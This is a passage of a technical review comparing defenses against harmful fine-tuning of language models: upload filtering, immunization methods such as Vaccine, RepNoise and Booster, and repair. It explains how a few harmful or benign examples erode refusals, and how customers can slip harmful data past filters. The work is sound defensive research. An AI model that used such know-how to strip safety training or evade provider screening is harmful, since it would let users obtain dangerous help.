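# Protecting safety training from fine-tuning: data filtering, immunization and repair compared

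## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and where a defender can act

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Some of that text is dangerous, and a model that has only been pretrained will readily continue it. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model to give answers they prefer. Research papers usually call both kinds of training safety alignment.

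Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for one job, such as sorting customer complaints. Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, which is why later fine-tuning can weaken it. Each round of training changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, and can overwrite changes made by an earlier round.

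Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken safety training. In the best-known result, recounted in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on as few as 10 harmful examples. It then gave harmful answers to more than 90% of their test requests, while keeping its general abilities. Harmless data can do damage too. In an experiment cited in *GradShield* (2026), Guan and colleagues pushed a model toward harmful behavior with 100 benign examples, picked because they were statistical outliers. One explanation, from *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), is that the training objective rewards doing the task but not continuing to refuse harmful requests.

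### One fine-tuning job from start to finish

Companies such as OpenAI and Mistral have offered fine-tuning as a service, in which the user uploads examples and the provider trains the model and hosts the result. According to *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), the service appeals to users because they need no machine-learning expertise or large computers, and can adapt a proprietary model that nobody outside the company could otherwise train. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, train and run.

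*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, works through a job of this kind with real numbers. It uses Llama2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The model is small and old by current standards, but much of the research still relies on it.

1. The provider safety-trains the model. Huang and colleagues made 50 passes over 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. *Immunization acts here.* The provider alters the safety training, before any user has turned up, so that later training does less damage.
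2. A user uploads 1,000 examples. Most come from SST2, a set of film-review sentences with labels for positive or negative sentiment. A share p, the harmful ratio, consists of harmful questions with compliant answers. At p = 0.1 the upload holds 100 harmful examples and 900 benign ones. *Data filtering acts here*, on the upload, before the model learns from it.
3. The provider fine-tunes the model on the upload, in this case for 20 passes.
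4. *Repair acts here*, on the finished parameters. The provider then hosts the model and the user starts sending it prompts.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) represents the upload as a mixture, D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H, where D_B is the benign task data, D_H is the harmful data, and p is the harmful share. The provider does not know p in advance. When p = 0, the fine-tuning is benign.

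Both rounds of training in this example use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W, whereas LoRA leaves W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have about 65,000 between them. Training fewer numbers makes each job much cheaper, which matters to a company that runs thousands of them.

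Papers name the stages slightly differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use the terms pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "alignment-stage immunization" and "post-tuning repair". Both the survey by Huang and colleagues and *Surgery* (2026) place data filtering in the fine-tuning stage. This is a little awkward, because a filter changes the data and can leave the training procedure unchanged. Other defenses in that stage change the fine-tuning algorithm, for instance by mixing refusals into each job or by penalizing movement away from the safety-trained model. They serve here only as comparison points.

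In a fine-tuning service, the user controls only the data, while the provider chooses the algorithm and its settings. The user may be malicious or careless. Huang and colleagues think carelessness is more common, and the malicious user they describe wants to frame the provider by drawing harmful answers from its servers. A simpler motive is wanting a model that will help with something harmful. Either way, the data look the same to the provider.

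The survey also assumes that the provider has two datasets, one pairing harmful questions with refusals and the other pairing them with harmful answers. For a fair test, neither dataset should contain the attacker's examples, because otherwise the results wouldn't show whether the defense works on examples it wasn't built with.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to repeat the full safety training after every fine-tuning job. The safety dataset is large, so repeating the training for each customer costs too much, and the extra training may weaken what the model learned from the customer's data. Repair methods therefore try to restore safety with less work, but they still add some to every fine-tuning request, as do defenses that act during fine-tuning. The provider needs to immunize a model only once, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, give this as their reason for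 preferring immunization.

### Measuring the damage and the defense

Almost every experiment measures a harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful test prompts that a judge marks as harmful, so lower is better. Task accuracy measures how well the fine-tuned model performs the user's task. For SST2, it is the share of sentences the model classifies correctly, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it is the share of correct final answers.

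The harmful score depends heavily on the judge. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, some researchers use a moderation model to flag each answer, others ask GPT-4 to rate it on a five-point scale, and others search it for set phrases. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same name. The choice of judge can also change which defense looks best. When Akram and colleagues compared several immunized models after an attack, one had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation model (0.315), while another had the highest refusal rate (50%). They used ten prompts and one training run per model, far too few to rank the methods, but their results show that refusing more often and producing less harmful text are separate measurements.

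Under the survey's definition, a successful defense has both *resistance* and *stability*. Resistance means that the harmful score stays low after the model has trained on the user's data for enough steps. Stability means that task accuracy is about as high with the defense as without it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a provider could get perfect resistance by discarding the user's data or perfect stability by adding no defense.

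Task accuracy and safety conflict in an ordinary fine-tuning job. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GSM8K data mixed with harmful examples, keeping the harmful share at 20% while varying the total number of examples. More data raised both task accuracy and the harmful score. A provider therefore can't solve the problem just by training on less data, because the customer will notice the lower accuracy.

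Task accuracy does not reveal the loss of safety either. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on SST2 data mixed with increasing proportions of harmful examples. The model's harmful score climbed, while its accuracy on SST2 hardly changed. Akram and colleagues conclude that a provider that checks only task accuracy will not see that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

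### Two kinds of damage

Training works by lowering a quantity known as the loss. For a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, the loss is

loss(x, y) = − Σ log π(y_l | x, y_1, …, y_{l−1}), summed over l = 1 to L,

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. A low loss means that the model finds the answer likely. At each step the provider takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient g (the direction in which the average loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters w a short way against it: w_new = w − ηg, with η the learning rate. The standard procedure averages over the batch without regard to content, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a harmful example pulls on the parameters in the same way as a benign one.

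The survey by Huang and colleagues tracks two losses through safety training and fine-tuning. The first, f(w), is the loss on safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals. The second, h(w), is the loss on harmful examples, which pair harmful questions with answers that comply. Good safety training leaves f near zero and h high. Harmful fine-tuning then raises f and lowers h.

**The loss on safety examples rises.** In their experiments for Vaccine, Huang and colleagues found that f after fine-tuning grew with the harmful ratio p. In a model without safety training, f started high and stayed there, as expected, since there was nothing to forget. They also compared the output of each attention layer (a part of the model that combines information from different tokens) on the same safety examples before and after fine-tuning, and the distance between the two outputs also grew with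 p. They call this harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it causes the loss of refusals, because the shifted outputs may no longer carry the right information about the question. Their evidence is that the drift and f rise together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. The later survey, which shares authors with Vaccine, still treats it as unsettled whether every harmful fine-tuning attack produces the drift.

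**The loss on harmful examples falls.** For Booster, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on purely harmful data and, separately, on pure SST2, tracking the model step by step. On the harmful data, the loss on harmful examples, h, fell quickly and the harmful score rose. h also fell on harmful examples the model had never trained on. This helps explain why a small upload can do so much damage, since training a model to answer some harmful questions makes it more likely to answer others. Training on SST2 raised h slightly and barely changed the harmful score.

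SST2 may be a favorable choice of benign task, though. In the survey's repeat of the experiment with GSM8K, purely benign data also lowered h, though by less than harmful data did, and the harmful score did not rise significantly. The survey's tentative explanation is that GSM8K, as a set of questions and answers, resembles the harmful data more than a classification task does. So a drop in h does not by itself mean that the model has stopped refusing. The size of the drop and the change in f presumably both matter.

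The survey describes the rise in f as forgetting of safety knowledge and the fall in h as a revival of harmful knowledge from pretraining. Forgetting can happen without revival. A model that bad training has reduced to gibberish has forgotten its refusals but is no use to an attacker. In a normal attack the two tend to happen together, because in a safety-trained model most of the probability that moves to a compliant answer comes from refusals.

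Filtering is mainly meant to prevent the fall in h by removing the examples that cause it. A good filter also prevents any rise in f that those examples would cause, but not forgetting caused by the benign examples it leaves in. Among immunization methods, Vaccine is designed to keep f low even when the layers' outputs shift, while Booster is designed to slow the fall in h. Some repair methods restore parts of the safety-trained model to lower f again. Others, such as Antidote, aim to undo the fall in h by deleting parameters identified as linked to harmful answers.

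Huang and colleagues describe two results that would count as complete success. In one, the model learns the harmful examples perfectly but still refuses every other harmful question. In the other, the model cannot learn the harmful examples at all. Researchers have worked toward the second result, but Huang and colleagues knew of no successful attempt at the first.

### Where the advocates disagree

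Most researchers in the field accept the account so far. They part company on four questions.

One open question is which defense does best when all of them face the same attack. Most papers test a new method with a model, data and judge that the researchers chose themselves. Huang and colleagues reviewed about thirty defenses and noted which attacks each had been tested against. They declined to rank them because some had been tested only on harmful data and others only on benign data, and even attacks of the same type used different datasets.

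Results also differ on whether benign data alone can weaken safety training. This matters because a filter that looks for harmful content has nothing to remove when p = 0, so it can't prevent any damage that benign data do. In their tests for Vaccine, Huang and colleagues found that benign data alone did not effectively break the safety training on any of their three datasets. Li and colleagues tested newer models and found that purely benign examples could compromise safety in models that had already been instruction-tuned.

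The available defenses also depend on who controls the training. A provider that runs the fine-tuning service can use any of them. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, because the user does everything after the download. Some researchers designed immunization methods for this situation, but the survey is pessimistic about any defense in it.

Finally, it is unclear whether combining defenses adds protection. Li and colleagues report that a defense from a single phase rarely works against attacks from another phase, which is a reason to use several at once. Nguyen and colleagues combine immunization with a modified fine-tuning algorithm. But two defenses may stop the same harmful examples and miss the same others, and each may separately reduce task accuracy.

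## The case for filtering the fine-tuning data

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change the model only through the examples they upload. A provider that removes the harmful examples therefore stops an ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack before training starts. Huang and colleagues observe that most research on defenses has gone into better training methods, and they suggest more work on the uploaded data, where the attack enters.

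In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned undefended models at several harmful ratios, in nearly the same job as the earlier Llama2-7B example, and used the BeaverTails moderation model as the judge. The harmful score was 1.3% with no harmful examples, 21.9% at a harmful ratio of 5%, 33.7% at 10% and 61.7% at 20%. A perfect filter would therefore have prevented nearly all of the damage on this task.

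Filtering also leaves the model and the training recipe unchanged, so the provider can keep the safety-trained model it has already tested and switch to a better filter later without retraining anything. It can measure a filter's errors on labeled examples without fine-tuning a model each time. Hu and colleagues also argue that a defense applied to the upload can be adapted to the data in it, while a defense built beforehand has to be designed for attacks that vary in ways that are hard to predict.

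Finally, a filter's decisions are easier to inspect than a change to the model's parameters. The provider can keep the text and score of each rejected example, check a sample of them by hand, and show the customer what it removed.

All of this concerns the customer's upload. Filtering the pretraining data is a separate defense, which only the model's developer can use.

### Judging each example by its content

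The simplest filter is a moderation classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It takes one training example, a question and its answer, and estimates how likely the example is to be harmful, sometimes adding a category such as violence or self-harm. The provider sets a threshold and deletes every example that scores above it. The classifier uses no information about the model that will train on the data or about the other examples in the upload.

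A general chat model is a poor substitute for a purpose-built classifier. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, asked language models to answer yes or no to whether each example was harmful to use for fine-tuning. The models did worse than random guessing at identifying harmful examples, and one of them, Vicuna-7B, rejected most of the dataset.

Purpose-built classifiers do much better, though they still make errors. Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails moderation model and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Take the earlier upload of 100 harmful and 900 benign examples (p = 10%). About 8 harmful examples get through (100 × 0.0771) and the customer loses about 33 useful ones (900 × 0.0364). That leaves 875 examples, of which about 0.9% are harmful. In general, if m is the share of harmful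 examples missed and r the share of harmless ones removed, the harmful ratio after filtering is

p_after = p m / (p m + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The table applies the same two error rates to other uploads of 1,000 examples.

| Harmful ratio before | Harmful examples left | Useful examples lost | Harmful ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| 10% | 8 | 33 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 15 | 29 | 2.0% |
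| 50% | 39 | 18 | 7.4% |

The largest loss of useful data falls on customers who uploaded nothing harmful and so get nothing in return.

### Why a low harmful ratio can still be unsafe

Cutting the harmful ratio from 10% to 0.9% does not necessarily lower the harmful score in proportion. Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with 10 harmful examples, close to the 8 that remain here after filtering. The comparison is imperfect, since their dataset contained only harmful examples, while here the 8 are mixed with 867 benign ones.

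Hu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 1.3% with no harmful data and 21.9% at p = 5%. If the score only rises as p increases, it should lie between those two figures at p = 0.9%. A straight line between them would give about 5%. But the first five percentage points of harmful data raised the score by more than any later five did, so the curve may be steepest near zero, in which case 5% is too low.

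The number of harmful examples matters as well as their share. If the same classifier filtered an upload of 100,000 examples with p = 10%, the ratio would again be 0.9%, but about 770 harmful examples would remain. Nguyen and colleagues found that the harmful score rose with dataset size even when the harmful share stayed fixed. The harmful examples that get through are also the ones that looked harmless to the classifier, so they may do more or less damage than the average harmful example.

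Fine-tuning can still damage safety after every example labeled harmful has been removed. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-chat on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, 30% of them labeled harmful, and measured a harmful score of 40.9%. When they used the labels to remove every harmful example, which no real filter could do, the score fell only to 32.0%. They explain that some examples labeled benign still damage safety. Hu and colleagues measured a score of just 1.3% on clean film reviews, and the difference is probably due in large part to the data. BeaverTails consists of answers to risky questions, so even its acceptable answers are much closer to the harmful ones than film reviews are, and a harmful-or-benign label will be wrong or arbitrary in many cases.

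### Looking for outliers in the model's representations

A moderation classifier needs many labeled examples. Choi and colleagues wanted a filter that would need few labels and use the model's internal representations of each example. Their method, SAFT (safety-aware fine-tuning), takes the whole uploaded dataset as input.

1. Run each example through the language model and record its embedding z_i, the list of numbers by which one of the model's layers represents it. Layers near the middle of Llama-2 worked best.
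2. Subtract the average embedding, so that a typical example lies near zero.
3. Stack the embeddings into a matrix and factorize it by singular value decomposition. This yields v, the single direction along which the examples differ most.
4. Score each example by s_i = (z_i · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the examples whose score exceeds a threshold, which Choi and colleagues chose with the help of 100 labeled examples, and fine-tune on the rest.

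An example 3 units from the average along v scores 9, and one half a unit away scores 0.25. The method assumes that harmful examples lie farther out than benign ones and in a common direction. This is plausible when a minority of harmful examples is mixed into fairly uniform data, but less so when the data varies a lot for innocent reasons. If a customer's data were in two languages, the direction of greatest variation might well reflect language.

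In practice the detection is weak. SAFT's AUROC on the mixture with 30% harmful data was 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SAFT caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. Out of 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful, that means it removed 530 harmful and 452 benign ones and left 370 harmful ones, which lowered the harmful share from 30% to about 18%.

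The fine-tuned model was nonetheless safer. At p = 30% its harmful score was 29.6%, compared with 40.9% without filtering. Deleting the same number of examples at random lowered the score to 37.5%, so about a third of the improvement came from training on less data. At p = 25% SAFT lowered the score from 39.9% to 28.8%.

Oddly, 29.6% is also lower than the 32.0% that perfect filtering by label achieved. Choi and colleagues suggest that SAFT removes some of the benign-labeled examples that damage safety. That could be right, but the 452 benign examples it removed would have to affect safety more than the 370 harmful ones it left in, which seems unlikely. The gap is small enough that some of it may be noise.

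SAFT reportedly missed 41% of harmful examples, while the moderation classifier missed under 8%. Choi and colleagues tested SAFT and Huang and colleagues tested the classifier separately, so we can't use these figures to rank the two methods. But Choi and colleagues compared SAFT with prompting and random deletion, and neither is a strong baseline. The better argument for SAFT is that it needs only 100 labels.

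### Ranking examples by their effect on safety

Whether an example looks harmful is only a proxy for what the provider cares about, which is whether training on it makes the model less safe. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, try to measure that effect directly. Their filter takes three inputs: the upload, a safety-trained model, and a trusted set of safe examples. It gives each uploaded example i a weight a_i and looks for the weights that solve

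minimize over a: loss on the trusted set at w*(a), where w*(a) = the parameters that minimize Σ a_i loss(w; z_i).

SEAL treats data selection as a bilevel problem. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted upload, and the outer problem is to adjust the example weights until that model also does well on the trusted examples. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every trial set of weights, so SEAL updates the model and the example weights together in small steps.

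SEAL updates the weight of each uploaded example by comparing the example's loss on two copies of the model. One copy trains on the weighted upload alone, and the other trains on the upload and the trusted set together. If the example is a compliant answer to a harmful question, the first copy can learn it easily, while the second is also learning safe behavior and fits it less well. The gap between the losses is therefore large, and the example's weight falls. After training, SEAL ranks the examples by weight and keeps a fixed top share, which was 80% in the main tests. To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped the first copy in their experiments and treated its loss as zero. This makes the score cruder, because a benign example that is merely hard to learn will also have a high loss and may drop down the ranking.

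Shen and colleagues measured success by win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so 50% is a tie. On HEx-PHI, a set of prompts that ask for harmful help, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on SEAL's selection won 69.3% of comparisons, against 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80% of the data. This is clear evidence that the ranking helps, although win rate doesn't measure how many of the preferred answers were still harmful.

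Two features of the test favored SEAL. The upload had 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, so about 20% of it was suspect, and SEAL discarded 20%. A provider that does not know p can't match the cut to it. With 1,000 examples and p = 30%, even a perfect ranking would leave 100 harmful examples after a 20% cut, and with p = 0 the same cut would discard 200 good ones. The trusted set also came from the same collection, SlimOrca, as the ordinary instructions in the upload, so SEAL could have done well partly by telling one source from another. A real customer's data would rarely share a source with the provider's trusted set. SEAL's advantage did not depend on keeping exactly 80% of the data, though. On a second model, Merlinite-7B, safety stayed close to its level before fine-tuning when SEAL kept anywhere between 20% and 80%.

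Hu and colleagues' Bayesian Data Scheduler uses a similar comparison of losses but deletes nothing. It adjusts each example's weight during fine-tuning, so that suspect examples count for less and less. The weight rises when the example's loss is below the weighted average for the upload and falls when it is above. When Hu and colleagues instead judged each example by its own loss alone, every weight fell and the model learned little from the customer's data. With the relative standard, the harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 1.6% for harmful ratios from 5% to 20%, and accuracy on SST2 was slightly higher than without the defense.

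Those scores are much better than SAFT's, but the lower weights may not be the only reason, because the method also trains the model on refusals during fine-tuning. When every uploaded example was harmful, leaving nothing benign to shift weight toward, the harmful score was still only 1.8%, presumably largely because of the refusals. The method also loses one advantage of filtering, since the provider has to change its training recipe to use it.

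### How far providers screen uploads

Commercial services also screen uploads, but unlike the methods above, they tend to reject a whole file. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service, as of March 2025, describes an automatic check while the training data are being imported. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job. If the data pass, Azure tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

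The evidence about OpenAI is more indirect. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three GPT-4.1 models that users can fine-tune and explains how to build and upload a dataset, train a model and evaluate it. Huang and colleagues say in one place that OpenAI and Google filter uploads, and in another only that OpenAI seems to. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum support the claim. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user says OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe after its public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in it. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, indicates that OpenAI, like Microsoft, also tests the finished model. The user who started it complains that a dataset that had previously produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply mentions an update from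 OpenAI to prevent this.

None of these sources gives an error rate, and the users have every reason to call their own data clean. The sources do show that the record of rejections, one of the main attractions of filtering, may not reach the customer in a useful form. *Fine-tuning blocked* says that OpenAI had not explained what triggers a block or how to fix it. Azure's message is more helpful because it names categories of harm, but someone with 1,000 examples would still want to know which ones to change.

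Rejecting whole files also makes false alarms a bigger problem. At the error rate Huang and colleagues measured, a clean file of 1,000 examples would contain about 36 false alarms, so a provider that rejected any file with one flagged example would turn away almost every honest customer. Providers therefore have to tolerate some flags or count only severe ones, as Azure does, and either choice lets more harmful examples through.

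### Errors, lost data and cost

Huang and colleagues consider a simple moderation filter insufficient because it makes errors. An advocate can reply that, even with those errors, cutting the number of harmful examples from 100 to 8 is a large gain for little effort. The provider can also lower the threshold. When Choi and colleagues tightened SAFT until it discarded more than half of the data, the harmful score fell to 26.3%. Testing the finished model, as Azure does, also gives the provider a second chance to catch what the filter missed, although the test can only block a bad model, not repair it. These measures work best against careless customers. A malicious customer can write harmful data to evade a filter, and error rates measured on ordinary harmful examples do not show how often that would succeed.

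The loss of useful data is harder to judge. Losing 33 random examples out of 900 would hardly matter, but the filter removes the ones that look dangerous. Those may be the most valuable examples in the file for a customer training a model to answer questions about poisoning or to sort abusive messages.

The published results are reassuring but do not cover this case. Choi and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness even under their strictest setting. However, they measured helpfulness by similarity to reference answers, and the scores barely changed whatever they did to the data, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss. Shen and colleagues found that a model trained on the 80% of the data selected by SEAL did slightly better on ordinary instructions than one trained on all of it. The Bayesian Data Scheduler lowers an example's weight, which is gentler than deleting it,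 and this is a point in its favor for customers with sensitive but legitimate data.

The compute and money that filtering takes depend almost entirely on the kind of filter. A moderation classifier processes each example once, whereas the fine-tuning job that Huang and colleagues describe goes over each example 20 times. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the company's moderation tool is free, but the page recommends it for checking a model's output and doesn't mention training data. SAFT needs one pass through the language model per example, plus the factorization.

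SEAL takes much more compute. Shen and colleagues needed 14 to 20 hours to train the selector, depending on which small model they used for it, and then 13 hours to fine-tune Merlinite-7B on 80% of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of it took 16 hours. They point out that the selection only has to be done once for a given dataset, but a fine-tuning service receives a new dataset with almost every job. Keeping only 20% of the data cuts the total to 17 hours with the smaller selector. However, a random 20% improved safety about as much as SEAL's choice did (15.2 points against 14.5), so training the selector brought no safety benefit at that level.

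Hu and colleagues partly address the problem of new datasets by training a small network of 125 million parameters to assign the weights, so that it can score new data without being retrained. After training on SST2 film reviews, the network assigned weights to a mixture of news articles and harmful examples, and the model fine-tuned with those weights had a harmful score of 2.8%. If this result holds for more varied uploads, a provider could train the network once and reuse it across customers.

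## The case for immunizing the model beforehand

A filter has to examine every upload, and it doesn't help if someone trains the model on their own computer. Immunization avoids both problems because the developer does all the work before anyone fine-tunes the model.

The first argument for immunization is that it adds little computing time per job when a model is fine-tuned many times. When Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama2-7B, ordinary safety training took 0.54 hours and Booster took 1.86. Each later fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours either way. Spread over 1,000 jobs, the extra 1.32 hours comes to less than five seconds per job.

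Immunization also requires no knowledge of the customer's data. Huang and colleagues point out that, unlike their method Vaccine, earlier ways of preparing a model against forgetting needed the data it would later train on, which a provider doesn't have until the customer supplies it.

For open-weight models, the most important argument for immunization is that any copy of the weights includes the protection. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so they may be liable if they release a model that anyone can easily turn to harmful use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Noising* that attackers can also steal the weights of unreleased models.

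Rosati and colleagues also define a defense as successful if pushing the model past some threshold of harmfulness would take more training steps than the attacker's budget allows, even if a larger budget would be enough to corrupt it. The model must still learn harmless tasks about as easily as before, since a developer could otherwise "immunize" it by making it impossible to fine-tune at all.

### Making refusals withstand a disturbance

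Vaccine starts from the harmful embedding drift described earlier. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The extra term is the drift. The developer can't know ΔW in advance, so Vaccine substitutes the most damaging disturbance of a limited size and trains the model to refuse in spite of it. The objective is

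minimize over w: max f(w, ε), taken over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here w stands for the model's parameters and f for the loss on safety examples. The disturbance ε = (ε_1, …, ε_L) has one part for each of the model's L layers, and Vaccine adds each part to its layer's output. The developer sets a limit ρ on the disturbance's overall size, ‖ε‖.

Finding the worst disturbance exactly would be slow, so Huang and colleagues approximate the loss by a straight line around the current outputs. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, the disturbance raises the loss by about Σ ε_l · g_l. For a fixed size, this sum is largest when the disturbance points along the gradient, so

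ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradients of all layers taken together. Suppose a model has two layers with one output each, and the gradients are 0.3 and 0.4. Then ‖g‖ = 0.5, and with ρ = 2 the disturbance is (1.2, 1.6). It raises the loss by about 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.0.

Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model. The first finds the disturbance, and the second applies it and updates the parameters to lower the loss. Huang and colleagues also tried random disturbances, which take less compute. At one setting, random disturbances gave a harmful score of 56.0% and an accuracy of 73.8% on SST2, the film-review task. Worst-case disturbances with ρ = 2 gave 49.0% and 93.6%, so the direction of the disturbance matters.

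The gain over ordinary safety training was modest, though. At a harmful ratio of 10%, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 55.2% to 48.2%, and at 20%, it lowered the score only from 60.0% to 56.6%. A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers accuracy. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and SST2 accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

### Removing what the attacker would recover

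Vaccine protects the refusals and leaves the harmful knowledge from pretraining where it is. Rosati and colleagues think that this knowledge is the real problem. They cite evidence that safety training mostly routes around harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why an attacker can recover them so quickly. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information the attacker would build on. It minimizes

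ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

- ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless examples, including safe answers to harmful questions. Lowering it preserves refusals and ordinary abilities.
- ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful examples, called h(w) earlier. The minus sign means that training raises it.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random noise. Lowering it scrambles those representations.
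- α and β set the weight of the second and third terms.

The noise term is included because a model can have a high loss on harmful text for a superficial reason. Its last layers may suppress harmful answers while the earlier layers still represent them in detail, and an attacker then only has to undo the suppression. If the representations carry no information about the harmful text, the later layers cannot recover it.

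Rosati and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama2-7B on 10,000 harmful examples. They used a classifier trained on BeaverTails to score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The attack raised the undefended model's average score from 0.05 to 0.74. A version immunized without the noise term reached 0.70, while one immunized with full RepNoise reached 0.12. The noise term therefore accounted for nearly all the protection against this attack.

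Another experiment supports the idea that the protection has to reach deep into the model. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so layers during immunization, an attack with 1,000 examples raised the average to 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Freezing the last dozen layers made almost no difference.

RepNoise also resisted attacks using kinds of harm it had not trained on. When the immunization data omitted a category such as violence or privacy, an attack using that category produced average harmfulness scores of 0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.40 to 0.53 without the defense. However, all the categories came from BeaverTails, and Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with a different set of harmful questions can break the defense.

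### Rehearsing the attack

Booster and TAR (tampering attack resistance) both simulate harmful fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model. Booster simulates a single step. As before, f(w) is the loss on safety examples and h(w) the loss on harmful ones. Booster's objective is

minimize over w: f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

∇h(w) is the gradient of the harmful loss, so w′ is the model after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Dividing by ‖∇h(w)‖ gives the step a fixed length α. The number λ sets the weight of the bracketed term, which is the amount by which the step lowers the harmful loss.

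Huang and colleagues compare this with a simplified version of TAR that also takes only one step:

minimize over w: r(w) − λ h(w′).

Here r(w) is a loss that preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Because of the minus sign, training raises the harmful loss after the attack, regardless of its value before the attack.

Suppose a model's harmful loss is 3.0 before the simulated step and 2.2 after it. If the harmful answer were a single token, its probability would have risen from about 5% to about 11%. Booster penalizes the drop of 0.8, which adds 4.0 to the objective at λ = 5, the default used by Huang and colleagues. Simplified TAR rewards only the final loss of 2.2, and would give a larger reward for a higher loss. The table adds two more invented models and assumes that both methods simulate the same step.

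| Model | Harmful loss before the step | Harmful loss after the step | Drop (Booster wants it low) | Final value (TAR wants it high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| C | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Booster's second term favors model B because it barely shifts toward harmful answers, even though it starts out closest to giving them. TAR's term favors model C, which shifts the most toward harmful answers, because it still ends up farthest from giving them.

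Model B's pattern appears in real training runs. Huang and colleagues found that a Booster model began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary safety-trained model. But its loss fell more slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was well above the other model's.

An earlier version of Booster used an objective closer to TAR's, but the harmful loss grew without limit and the model ended up repeating one word in reply to every prompt. Penalizing the drop in harmful loss was more stable. For a small step size α, the drop is roughly α times the steepness of the harmful loss, so the penalty in effect steers the model toward parameters where that loss is nearly flat. With α = 0.1, a drop of 0.8 corresponds to a steepness of about 8.

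In the Booster paper's main test, which fine-tuned models on SST2 with 10% harmful data, Booster had a harmful score of 8.3%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary safety training, 28.3% for Vaccine and 32.1% for RepNoise. The scores were measured with the BeaverTails moderation model. Accuracy was about 93% for all four methods.

RepNoise barely helped here, although it was very effective in Rosati and colleagues' own test. Vaccine did poorly in that test, where its average after the attack with 10,000 examples was about the same as the undefended model's. The two tests used different attacks, one with purely harmful data and the other with only 10% harmful data. But each new method did best in the paper that introduced it, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than anyone else's.

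### What TAR does in full

The one-step formula leaves out most of what makes TAR distinctive. Tamirisa and colleagues simulate much longer attacks, in a loop:

1. Start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
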